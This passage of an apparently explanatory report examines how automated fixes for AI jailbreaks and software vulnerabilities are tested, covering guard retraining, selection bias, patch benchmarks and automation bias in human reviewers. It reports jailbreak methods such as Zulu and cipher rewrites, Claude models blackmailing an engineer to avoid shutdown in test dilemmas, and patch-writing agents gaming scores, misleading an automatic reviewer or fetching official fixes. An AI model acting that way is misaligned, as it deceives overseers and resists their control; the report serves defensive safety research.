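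Datasets assembled in good faith can also cause problems. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) reviewed 2,674 prompts that a public collection labelled as jailbreaks and kept only about a third for training a detector. Many of the others were role-play stories written for a single purpose, and some were harmless or borderline.

### From one example to a thousand

SISF writes each rule from a single failure, which gives it little to generalise from. To try to get more out of each example, Peng, Michael and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 imitations for each type of attack in an earlier paper, *Rapid Response* (2024). Each imitation used the same trick to ask for something else harmful. They then compared five ways of turning the imitations into a defence, including pattern rules and retraining a guard model.

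Retraining the guard worked best. After the guard was retrained using one real example of each of six attack types, the attack success rate fell more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same types and more than 15-fold on altered versions, such as requests in Morse code when the example had used a simpler cipher. If half of the attacks had succeeded before, about 0.2% of the same-type attacks and 3% of the altered ones would succeed afterwards. Pattern rules cut the success rate of same-type attacks more than 15-fold, but lost more of their effect on altered ones.

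All five defences made the system refuse more harmless requests. The retrained guard added the fewest refusals, partly because Peng and colleagues set its blocking threshold to match the old refusal rate. Matching refusal rates is a sensible way to compare patches, since a guard can always stop more attacks by blocking more requests. But the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection of chatbot conversations, so the guard might refuse harmless requests more often in other traffic.

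The target models and attacks are from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures are probably out of date. The comparison between the defences is still useful for routing, because it suggests that blocking a replay of the original attack is weaker evidence that a fix works when the fix is a pattern rule than when it is a retrained guard.

### Retraining a guard on its own labels

Attacks also change gradually, as people discover and share new jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

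They then retrained the detector every week on new prompts, using its own classifications as the labels. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, which matched the result of retraining with human labels. The detector already classified most of each week's prompts correctly, so retraining kept it up to date with the newest jailbreaks before they had changed much.

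This worked only because it had a good starting point. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught when the detector wrongly blocks 1% of harmless prompts.

| Weekly retraining | After one month of human labels | After one week of human labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| With human labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| With its own labels | 99.8% | 97.5% |

After only a week of human labels, the detector made more mistakes and was then retrained on them as if they were correct. It ended up slightly worse than a detector that was never updated.

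Piet and colleagues also tried retraining the detector on only the half of the prompts it was least confident about. Starting from a full month of human labels, the detector caught 97.8% of jailbreaks, again slightly less than with no retraining. A pipeline that routes by confidence would send these uncertain cases to people, and this result suggests retraining on them only after people have labeled them.

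Self-training also depends on attacks changing slowly. When tested on two kinds of computer-generated attack that were not in its training data, the detector caught 14% of the prompts that produced harmful answers for one kind and 10% for the other. If such attacks appeared in real traffic, the detector would label most of them harmless, and weekly retraining on those labels would teach it to keep letting them through.

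The team built a separate monitor to find unfamiliar attacks. It removes the harmful request from a suspicious prompt, inserts ten other harmful requests in turn, and checks whether the model answers them. The monitor caught 79% and 51% of the same attacks. It also flagged about 1% of harmless prompts, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts instead of automatically retraining on its results.

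The results probably overstate how well self-training works. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates, which the researchers sampled by popularity on a website, and the study assumed that attackers don't adapt to the detector. The false positive rate of 0.1% is also hard to reproduce without human labels, because an operator needs a few thousand prompts known to be harmless to find the threshold for that rate.

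### How a patch can block everyone who writes in Zulu

A guard can learn to stop an attack by blocking everything that looks like it. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a small guard that measures how unusual each prompt is compared with the guard's training data. An unusual prompt triggers an update, which changes only a small set of added weights. In tests on ten attack types, the guard typically reached its best defence after two updates. After all the updates, it stopped every test attack.

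One attack type involved translating harmful requests into Zulu. The updates used only prompts already known to be attacks, so they included no harmless requests in Zulu. The guard could therefore have reached a perfect score by flagging every request in Zulu. The check for side effects would not have revealed this, because it used prompts from the same collection as the guard's original training data.

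In real use, harmless prompts would trigger updates too. The detector seems to have flagged about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts as unusual, based on its reported precision. At that rate, if 1% of traffic were attacks, about four out of five updates would come from harmless prompts.

Yang and colleagues report the effect on ordinary prompts as an F1 score, which stayed at about 85%. When they retrained all of the guard's weights, F1 was only 80%. The test set had 640 unsafe prompts and 314 safe ones. If F1 refers to the unsafe prompts, as it usually does, a guard that blocked every prompt would have scored 80.3%. The fully retrained guard may therefore have blocked nearly everything, but checking this would require the false positive rate, which they don't report.

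One remedy is to train on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a guard that the Chinese technology company Sangfor updates this way. When attackers began to rewrite requests in classical Chinese, the system generated both harmful and harmless requests in classical Chinese. When the problem was help with gambling, its harmless examples were also about gambling, such as advice against it. A guard trained on both kinds of request has to learn what the person wants, because it can't tell them apart by topic.

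Sangfor also uses people at a different point in the process, to confirm that each failure is real before the system generates any training data. This removes most of the needless patches that SISF's judge would cause. An update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 confirmed threats without further help, and people took over on the other one.

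Even a properly measured false positive rate depends heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. In Slater's test, Llama Guard 4 blocked 43% of harmless prompts. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a guard from the same family blocked 1.8% of 1,805 harmless prompts. The two tests may have used different versions of the guard, but a gap this large suggests that a team can't rely on a rule such as "block at most 2% of harmless requests" unless it measures the rate on its own traffic.

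### Why the best of 20 patches looks better than it is

When a pipeline writes several patches for one failure, it will usually ship the one with the highest score. Suppose 20 patches each stop 70% of attacks, and the team tests each one on 50 attack prompts. The standard deviation of a patch's score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.065

or 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average nearly 1.9 standard deviations above the true value, so the winner will look about 82% effective. It is no better than the other 19, only luckier.

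This can make a release threshold ineffective. If the team ships any patch that stops at least 80% of the test attacks, each of these 20 patches has an 8% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 81%.

Amazon's RuleForge could have this problem, since each of its five candidate rules needs only eight right answers out of ten to pass. A poor rule that sorts 60% of requests correctly has a 17% chance of passing. If all five candidates were that poor and their errors were independent, at least one would pass 60% of the time, even before RuleForge starts revising them, so its later checks, including human review, matter a lot.

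Larger tests reduce the inflation. With 200 prompts per patch, the winner in the first example would look about 76% effective. Retesting the winner on fresh prompts removes the bias completely, so its average score returns to 70%. A retest with 50 prompts still has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and the prompts are fresh only the first time they are used. If the team keeps writing new patches until one passes the same test, it is selecting for luck again.

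Some patches are better than others, so picking the one with the highest score is reasonable, but using that score as the confidence score is a mistake.

### Fixes that fit only the test

Testing a fix on new prompts of the same kind can't show whether it works in different situations. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined this question using a failure in which Claude models in fictional dilemmas sometimes took harmful actions to protect themselves or reach a goal. In one scenario, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown.

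The obvious fix was to train the model on similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well. About 10,000 such examples reduced misbehaviour on the test from 22% to only 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger set of 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words) it fell to about 1%.

The researchers then tried a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. With only 3 million tokens, it matched the larger dataset on the test and did better on a separate audit of a wider range of misbehaviour. Confidence scores based on the original test would have been about equal for the two fixes.

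Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training a model on cases like those in a test can suppress a failure on that test without reducing it on separate audits. They call this risky because the test becomes less useful for detecting the underlying problem. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in unfamiliar situations, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Other changes between the two models may explain part of that difference.

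They also think direct training is sensible for a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak. Replaying the attack and its variants may then be enough to judge the fix. For a broad failure like deception, a pipeline needs a test that looks quite different from the examples used to make the fix.

### Automated researchers and separate audits

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran a much larger search for fixes with this kind of check. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents trained small open models and tried to improve the models' scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The overall score was a geometric mean,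 which falls to zero if any benchmark shows no improvement.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are too high because each is the best of roughly 150 attempts. They therefore kept one benchmark hidden from the agents and used it to choose among the leading methods. For the final test, they used Petri, which they had not used to choose the methods. Petri is an automatic audit that puts a model through simulated conversations.

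In these audits, the retrained models misbehaved less than the originals on almost every failure. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are good evidence that automatically written fixes can carry over to new situations, at least for well-understood failures that several benchmarks already measure. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not generalise.

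In another experiment, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But here the agents were trying to improve the model's score on the Petri audit itself, so the audit no longer counts as a separate test and the 65% is probably inflated.

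### Side effects beyond the target

Chen and colleagues automatically rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. A method that damaged some other ability could still have passed. In the experiments on larger models, they also rejected methods that made a model refuse more harmless requests or recognise more often that it was being tested. A model that recognises tests could behave well only during them, which would make a patch look more effective than it is.

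A fix for one failure can also make another worse. For example, Chen and colleagues note that training a model to respond consistently can reinforce its existing bad tendencies. When they worked on Claude Opus 4.8, they therefore had the agents address all ten failures together and rejected any method that made one significantly worse. A pipeline that tests each patch only against the failure that prompted it would miss any other failures the patch made worse.

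### When the patch writer cheats

The agents also tried to get high scores without improving the model. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other cases, agents copied the benchmarks' format in their training data or tried to mislead the automatic reviewer. Only one of the 39 attempts ranked in the top three for the failure it was meant to fix, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked.

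The 2.4% covers only the cheating that the monitor found. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, powered the agents, checked their code and searched for cheating afterwards. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that errors in automated safety research are correlated because the agents share weights, training and data. If so, the model checking a patch may miss mistakes made by the agent that wrote it, and a high confidence score from that model would add little assurance.

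People may also struggle to check this work. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases from the research group Arcadia Impact in which each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, full of jargon. Researchers who read the logs often misunderstood what had happened.

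## Tests of AI-written patches for software vulnerabilities

Fixes are easier to check in ordinary software than in AI systems. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is an input that takes advantage of it. After installing a patch, a tester can run the exploit again, try variations of it, and compare the patched program with the maintainers' repaired version. Several research groups have done this with AI-written patches, so there are good measurements of how often a patch that passes its tests is correct.

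The comparison with AI safety has limits because a safety patch rarely has a definite correct version. Testers can usually agree whether a filter should let a question through, but a retrained model could answer it in many acceptable ways, and two developers may disagree about whether it should answer at all. If graders make mistakes when they have a known good fix to compare with, they will probably make more without one.

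### How a patch can stop the crash and leave the bug

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) gives an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a Ruby program passes 15 or more values to a function, mruby's compiler should pack them into a list. A wrong number in the compiler's code sometimes prevented this, and another part of mruby then crashed when it tried to read a single value as a list. The maintainers corrected the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check, at the point of the crash, that rejects anything that isn't a list.

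The agent's patch stopped the reported crash, but the compiler still made the same mistake. Similar operations that the patch didn't guard could still crash. If the first value was a list, the program continued with the wrong data and gave no warning.

A patch can stop a crash by rejecting valid input. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* describes a bug in PHP's range function, which crashed when given a number and an empty array. One possible patch raises an error whenever either input isn't text. It stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but it rejects range(9.9, '0'), which PHP is supposed to accept. Only the test that the maintainers wrote for their own fix detects this error.

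The study ran the maintainers' new tests on AI-written patches for 112 real bugs. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 101 cases but passed the new tests in only 68, so about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed. The older Claude Sonnet 4 stopped 87 crashes and passed the new tests 49 times. Existing tests caught few of these failures, since about 95% of Opus 4.7's patches passed them. Some of the failed patches may be reasonable, because a maintainer's test can require one specific behaviour where several would be acceptable.

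### What a passed test is worth

PatchBench has 213 tasks in C and C++, and its checks are stricter. Shen and colleagues used fuzzing, which automatically generates large numbers of test inputs, to find other inputs that triggered each bug, typically more than 30. They also ran harmless inputs through the patched program and compared its output with that of a correctly repaired version. Finally, they reviewed some of the patches that passed all these tests.

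A good patch here is one that passed every check and fixed the whole cause of the bug. For the best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, the results imply the following.

| Evidence about the patch | Patches with that evidence | Share of those that are good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 213 | 55% |
| Blocks the original exploit | 207 | 57% |
| Blocks the variations too | 174 | 67% |
| Also behaves like the correct version | 126 | 93% |

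Blocking the original exploit is very weak evidence that a patch is good, because nearly every patch does it, good or bad. Used as a confidence score, this test would have an AUROC of about 0.53, barely better than chance. A pipeline that gave every passing patch a score of 0.97 would be right 57% of the time.

Even the 93% in the last row is below the 95.7% needed to skip review in the original patch example. It also depends on comparing the patched program with a correct version, which a team doesn't have when deciding whether to release a new patch. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one instead, but this can't distinguish intended changes from accidental ones.

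PatchBench includes only bugs whose cause lies away from the point of the crash, so these figures are probably worse than for ordinary bugs. The pattern is still relevant to safety patches. A pipeline that assigns high confidence after replaying the original jailbreak is relying on the kind of evidence in the second row of the table. Testing variations of the jailbreak and comparing behaviour on harmless inputs both help. Without the output comparison, the agents' average solve rate would have appeared 8 percentage points higher. The researchers inspected all 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison and found that every one was bad.

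Passing a test is even weaker evidence that a patch works when the patch writer has seen the test. On 62 bugs in the Go language, *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* compared Claude Sonnet 4's patches with and without access to the exploit code. With access, its patches blocked 16 more exploits but passed the maintainers' tests on only four more bugs. A similar effect is likely in safety pipelines, which usually show the writer the prompt that caused the failure, so developers should keep some related attacks hidden from the writer.

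### Tests that give away the answer or fail good patches

Test results can also be wrong because of how researchers set up the test. One agent with web access found the maintainers' fix within its first four actions. Another searched the project's history and copied an earlier fix for a related bug. A third found the official patch in a folder that the testers had left readable. The first two agents' patches passed both the exploit test and the maintainers' test, but they are poor evidence that the agents could fix a new bug.

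A model may also remember a public fix from its training. On an older benchmark, Shen and colleagues found that 25% of agents' patches were extremely similar to the official ones. Some simple bugs have only one obvious fix, so memory may not explain all of these similarities. PatchBench reduces the problem by moving old bugs into newer versions of the software and rewriting the code around them. Jailbreaks and defences against them are often public too, so a team that tests its pipeline on published attacks may overestimate how well the pipeline handles new ones.

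Grading errors can also make good patches look bad. One agent correctly fixed a bug in the Fiber web framework and also improved the project's tests. The maintainers' test changed the same file, so the grading software couldn't install their test and recorded the patch as a failure. Such conflicts occurred in as many as 32% of cases in one full run. A confidence score calibrated on results like these would be too low for good patches.

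These problems are common in published tests. In *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the same researchers reviewed 13 benchmarks and datasets. None of the five designed for AI agents addressed all nine pitfalls the researchers had identified.

### Why one side reports 26% and the other 86%

A public dispute in 2026 also centred on what counts as a successful patch. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 for 1Password, the password-manager company. They chose six recently disclosed vulnerabilities, including ones in Chrome and the Linux kernel, whose official fixes changed several places in the code.

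The models worked in three ways: a single attempt, repeated attempts with feedback from a validator, and free exploration. For each, the researchers wrote nine prompts that varied in how complete and correct their information was. Each model ran every combination 20 times, so it wrote 540 patches per vulnerability. The total across all models and vulnerabilities was 6,480. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the official fix.

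1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the outcomes for the remaining 6,080:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else important | 26.0% |
| Fixed it but changed unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left it unfixed, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

The 6,080 patches cover only six vulnerabilities, and success varied widely between them, so these percentages are less precise than a sample that large would usually give. The two models that wrote the patches also graded them. Each graded every patch, and the researchers averaged the results, partly because the models differed in how they graded their own work.

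In September, the security firm Trail of Bits published a reply titled *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. According to Wheeler's summary in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, the firm objected that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test their work, and that the models used only their default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit.

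Most of the gap between 86% and 26% comes from different definitions of success. A patch counts towards the 86% if it blocks one exploit, but towards the 26% only if it closes every known way to exploit the vulnerability and leaves the program's other behaviour intact. Ignoring changes to unrelated behaviour would raise 1Password's figure to 46%. The percentages also cover different sets of patches, since 3,067 is about half the number that 1Password graded. Wheeler notes that, according to the reply, 86% is far too generous as a measure of full repair.

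The misleading prompts explain only a small part of the low success rate. When the models were given correct, carefully checked guidance, 31% of their patches fully succeeded, compared with 15% when the guidance was wrong. The ban on testing and the default settings may have mattered more. 1Password has since acknowledged that its constraints may have limited the tools. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 57% of PatchBench's tasks, but its bugs and grading method were different.

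More than a third of the patches that fixed the vulnerability were fragile because they blocked the route to the dangerous code without making that code safe. For a flaw in Spring AI that let attackers run code through an unsafe evaluator, both models often neutralised particular characters in the user's input, when the proper fix was to replace the evaluator with a restricted one. The fragile version passed the test with the original exploit, but an attacker might find another input that it misses.

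Both sides had interests in the dispute. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a partnership with OpenAI in which its engineers used AI to find and fix bugs in open-source software, proposing 64 code changes in the first week. The 1Password paper criticised two patches from that project. *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) says that all three of the paper's authors had come to 1Password from Trail of Bits. Hussain, who also used to work at Trail of Bits, criticises the paper for arithmetic errors and for overlooking earlier research.

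The study also has no human baseline, as flyingpenguin's blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* points out. The post notes that in the two projects where the paper allows a check, the maintainers' own first fixes were defective. A team choosing between automatic release and human review needs to know how often people fail as well as how often the AI does, and two cases are far too few to estimate the human rate.

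### Sending maintainers fewer reports

Mierczuk and colleagues argue that judging a complex patch often takes as much understanding as writing one. If so, reviewing every AI-written patch could take more effort than it saves. Discarding weak findings before anyone writes or reviews a patch can reduce this work.

*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, codenamed MDASH. The pilot started with thousands of unchecked AI findings and ended with 99 verified, private reports on six open-source projects, or about 16 per project. Even if it started with only 2,000 findings, fewer than one in 20 became a report.

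Some of the discarded findings may have been correct but duplicates or too minor to report. Still, a pipeline that wrote a patch for every raw finding would have produced at least 20 patches for each report in the pilot. The pilot's numbers are for findings and don't include an error rate for patches.

### A competition that charged for wrong patches

In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours, looking for vulnerabilities in open-source software and writing patches. The systems also decided which patches to submit, and the contest gave them a reason to be selective.

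AIxCC (2025), the official scoring guide, awards up to 2 points for an exploit that proves a vulnerability and up to 6 for a patch. Both values fall by as much as half as the deadline approaches. To succeed, a patch has to stop every known exploit for at least one vulnerability, including exploits from rival teams. The guide then multiplies the team's points on each software project by

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

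where r is the share of its counted submissions that were accurate. If half are wrong, the team loses about 6% of its points. If 80% are wrong, it loses 41%.

*ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's report, states that the scoring encouraged accuracy by significantly penalizing false submissions. The penalty for a single bad patch was small, though. Suppose a system has earned 2 points for an exploit and can submit a patch worth 6. A good patch raises the total to 8, while a bad one lowers it to 1.875. Submitting therefore raises the expected score if the patch has more than about a 2% chance of being good.

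A system risked more when it linked the patch to the exploit for extra points, because a wrong link lost points and counted as another inaccurate submission. In the same example, a correct link would bring the total to 12 points, but a bad patch would leave 0.8. The break-even chance rises to about 11%, which is still very low for a release threshold, and a real operator using it would release many bad patches.

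The rules were also lenient about side effects. A patch that failed the tests of normal functionality earned no points, but it didn't lower the team's accuracy. The guide's reason is that developers routinely revise patches after failed tests. This makes sense for a proposed patch, but a live filter that blocks harmless requests affects users before anyone can revise it.

Repeated mistakes could still change the ranking. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK* that only 32% of the patches from the team Theori were accurate, and many of the wrong ones were for one or two projects. The accuracy penalty took 16.3 points from Theori and moved it from second place to third. Trail of Bits finished second, with 79% patch accuracy. In its own account, Trail of Bits (2025) attributes its result to its ability to submit correct patches linked to the right bugs.

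The teams mostly managed the risk with rules about evidence and timing. Three teams sometimes wrote patches for suspected vulnerabilities that they couldn't yet exploit. Theori held such patches for at least 45 minutes and considered how well its other patches had done. Another team waited until half the time had passed, and the third team waited until 30 minutes before the deadline. Waiting left more time to find an exploit but reduced the points a good patch could earn.

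Shellphish, the team with the strictest checks, fuzzed each patched program for about five minutes, and all its patches were accurate. But it earned 54 points for patches, while the winner earned 171 with a patch accuracy of 84%. Technical faults also held Shellphish back, so the strict checks don't explain the whole difference.

Automatic checks alone would have let many more bad patches through. In a separate experiment on the competition's vulnerabilities, Zhang and colleagues had two security experts examine patches that had passed every automatic check. The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from a simpler tool. One patch to an image library stopped a crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. These tools used models from 2025, and the same tools with newer models would probably do better. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the organisers also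 checked submitted patches by hand after the competition.

### Confidence and the fate of the patch

No published study appears to compare a tool's confidence in each security patch with what happened to the patch after release. The competition came close, because it recorded each system's submissions and whether they were correct. But the teams' filters were mostly fixed rules, so the results don't show whether a patch scored at 0.9 was better than one scored at 0.6. Theori's system, RoboDuck, used a model's token probabilities as a confidence signal, but only to sort possible bugs before patching.

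PatchBench offers limited evidence on whether a model can recognise its own mistakes. Shen and colleagues tested RoboDuck with GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model could end a run if it wasn't confident enough. If it was good at recognising its mistakes, the patches it finished should have been unusually reliable. RoboDuck fully solved 63 of the 99 tasks in which it blocked the original exploit, or 64%. Codex, with the same model, fully solved 126 of the 207 tasks in which it blocked the exploit, or 61%.

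That difference could easily be due to chance, and RoboDuck solved only half as many tasks. The comparison can't isolate the effect of confidence, because RoboDuck also stopped for technical reasons, such as failing to apply a patch, and Shen and colleagues don't report how many runs ended for each reason. A proper test would have the tool finish every patch and record its confidence before anyone checked the result.

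## Experiments with human reviewers

The worked examples so far assume that reviewers miss 30% of bad patches. That figure is invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real rate for AI safety patches. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people checked mammograms, phishing emails, program code and factual claims with help from AI. Their error rates ranged from under 20% to about 80%, depending heavily on the advice they saw.

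Automation bias can cause two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation, such as rejecting a good patch because a judge flagged it. If a reviewer instead approves a bad patch because nothing flagged it, that is an error of omission. Errors of omission are usually more dangerous for safety patches because the bad patch goes live.

### When the suggestion is wrong

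*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes one of the clearest experiments on automation bias, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. They made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

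| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the tool's suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong. The figures don't show how they would have done with no suggestion. A tool that was wrong 12 times in 40 would be unusually bad, and radiologists who used it for months might learn to distrust it.

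Wrong AI advice sometimes has no measurable effect on experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans, with and without AI markings. When the AI marked a harmless feature, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among moderately experienced readers it fell from 60% to 47%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the experts.

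### False alarms and false all-clears

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested both kinds of error with 167 professional security analysts. Each analyst classified 25 reported emails as malicious or harmless. One group worked without AI. Another saw the verdicts and reasons from Microsoft's phishing agent, with the emails it had flagged at the front of the queue. A third group got the emails in the same order but without the verdicts.

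The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two mistakes in each queue: a harmless email labelled malicious and a malicious one labelled harmless.

| Planted mistake | Analysts who got it wrong with the agent's verdicts | Analysts who got the same kind of email wrong without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless email labelled malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious email labelled harmless | 46% | 17% |

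The false alarms had little effect, but analysts who saw a false all-clear missed nearly three times as many malicious emails. The two groups also read the emails in different orders, which may explain part of the gap. A high confidence score on a patch is also an all-clear, so reviewers who see the scores may be worst at catching bad patches with high scores.

Bono, who works for Microsoft, concludes that analysts gain little from reading emails the agent has cleared. Microsoft's product already closes those emails automatically, much as a pipeline might ship high-scoring patches. Automatic closing let analysts find 3.1 times as many malicious emails per minute in a scenario where the agent caught 80% of malicious emails and 20% of the queue was malicious.

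The same figures also give a reason to read the emails the agent cleared. Out of 100 malicious emails, the agent would flag 80, and analysts would confirm 88% of those, or about 70. If they also read the cleared emails, they would catch 54% of the other 20, bringing the total to 81. They would have to read 25 emails for every five they would otherwise read, which may be too much for phishing but reasonable for a new checkpoint.

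### Advice that narrows attention

AI advice can also make reviewers miss problems by drawing their attention elsewhere. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed code. Those who started from an AI-written review concentrated on the places it mentioned and overlooked problems elsewhere. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes what is probably the same experiment, and adds that the AI reviews helped developers find more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones. The AI reviews also didn't save time or make developers more confident.

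A pipeline that sends reviewers the judge's reasons along with each patch could draw their attention away from other problems. For example, if the judge warns that a filter rule misses some attacks, reviewers may test more attacks and forget to check which harmless requests the rule blocks.

Advice can still do more good than harm. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who checked court files for default judgments, which are rulings against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The reviewers accepted some of the AI assistant's mistakes but caught most of them, and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors. The assistant was more accurate than unaided people on every legal requirement, so following it was usually a good choice. Reviewers of low-scoring patches, however, get advice on the cases where the software is least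 reliable.

### Are people better on the cases they receive?

Deferral improves accuracy only if people judge the deferred cases better than the software would. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from an AI model's answers. An AI fact-checker rated each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of ratings that agreed. The researchers used its verdict when confidence was above 0.62 and a majority vote of human raters otherwise.

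In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried a similar method on 1,586 harder and more varied questions, including ones about general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. They used GPT-5-mini and calibrated both the model's confidence and the human raters' confidence.

| | Fact-checking (Jain and colleagues) | Varied tasks (Xu and colleagues) |
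|---|---|---|
| AI alone, all cases | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| AI and people, split by confidence | 89.3% | 69.3% |
| AI alone, low-confidence cases | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People alone, low-confidence cases | 71.3% | 28.4% |

In the fact-checking experiment, people did better than the AI system on cases where its confidence was low. In the varied tasks, the cases that were hard for the AI system were even harder for people. People were right and the AI system was wrong on about 8.9% of the questions, so sending exactly those questions to people could have raised accuracy to nearly 78%. Routing by confidence identified almost none of them, because the scores were about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

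One of the tasks, SHADE-Arena, is fairly close to safety review because it involves spotting secret sabotage in records of an AI agent's work. A majority vote of people was right on 42% of these cases, and the AI system was right on 58%. The people were paid online participants, and engineers who know their own system should do better. But they still may not be better than the software on low-scoring patches, which a team can check by having both judge a sample of old patches with known outcomes.

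### What to tell the reviewer

Reviewers might behave differently if they know that the software has passed a case to them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 online participants whether photos from wildlife cameras contained an animal. An AI system had deferred on all 80 photos, and the researchers chose them so that its best guess was right on exactly half. Some photos came with a message that the AI system had deferred, some with its guess, some with both and some with neither.

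Participants were right most often, 61.9% of the time, when they were told only that the system had deferred, compared with 58.4% when they saw no message. Bondi and colleagues think the message may have made people concentrate harder by suggesting that the photo was difficult.

Showing participants the system's guess lowered their accuracy. When they saw a wrong guess without the deferral message, they were right only 41.9% of the time, which is below chance. Compared with no message, wrong guesses lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, while right guesses raised it by only 5.1. Participants already tended to agree with the system on photos it got right, so there were fewer answers to correct by showing a right guess.

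A deferral message can also mislead people when the system withholds only part of its advice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and an AI model scored each condition separately. For one group, the researchers replaced all the wrong scores, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you".

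| For the conditions with wrong or withheld scores | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong scores shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Scores withheld, with a message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong scores stopped the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed as many needed ones as when they saw those scores. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, or focused on the conditions that did have scores. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness could also have contributed.

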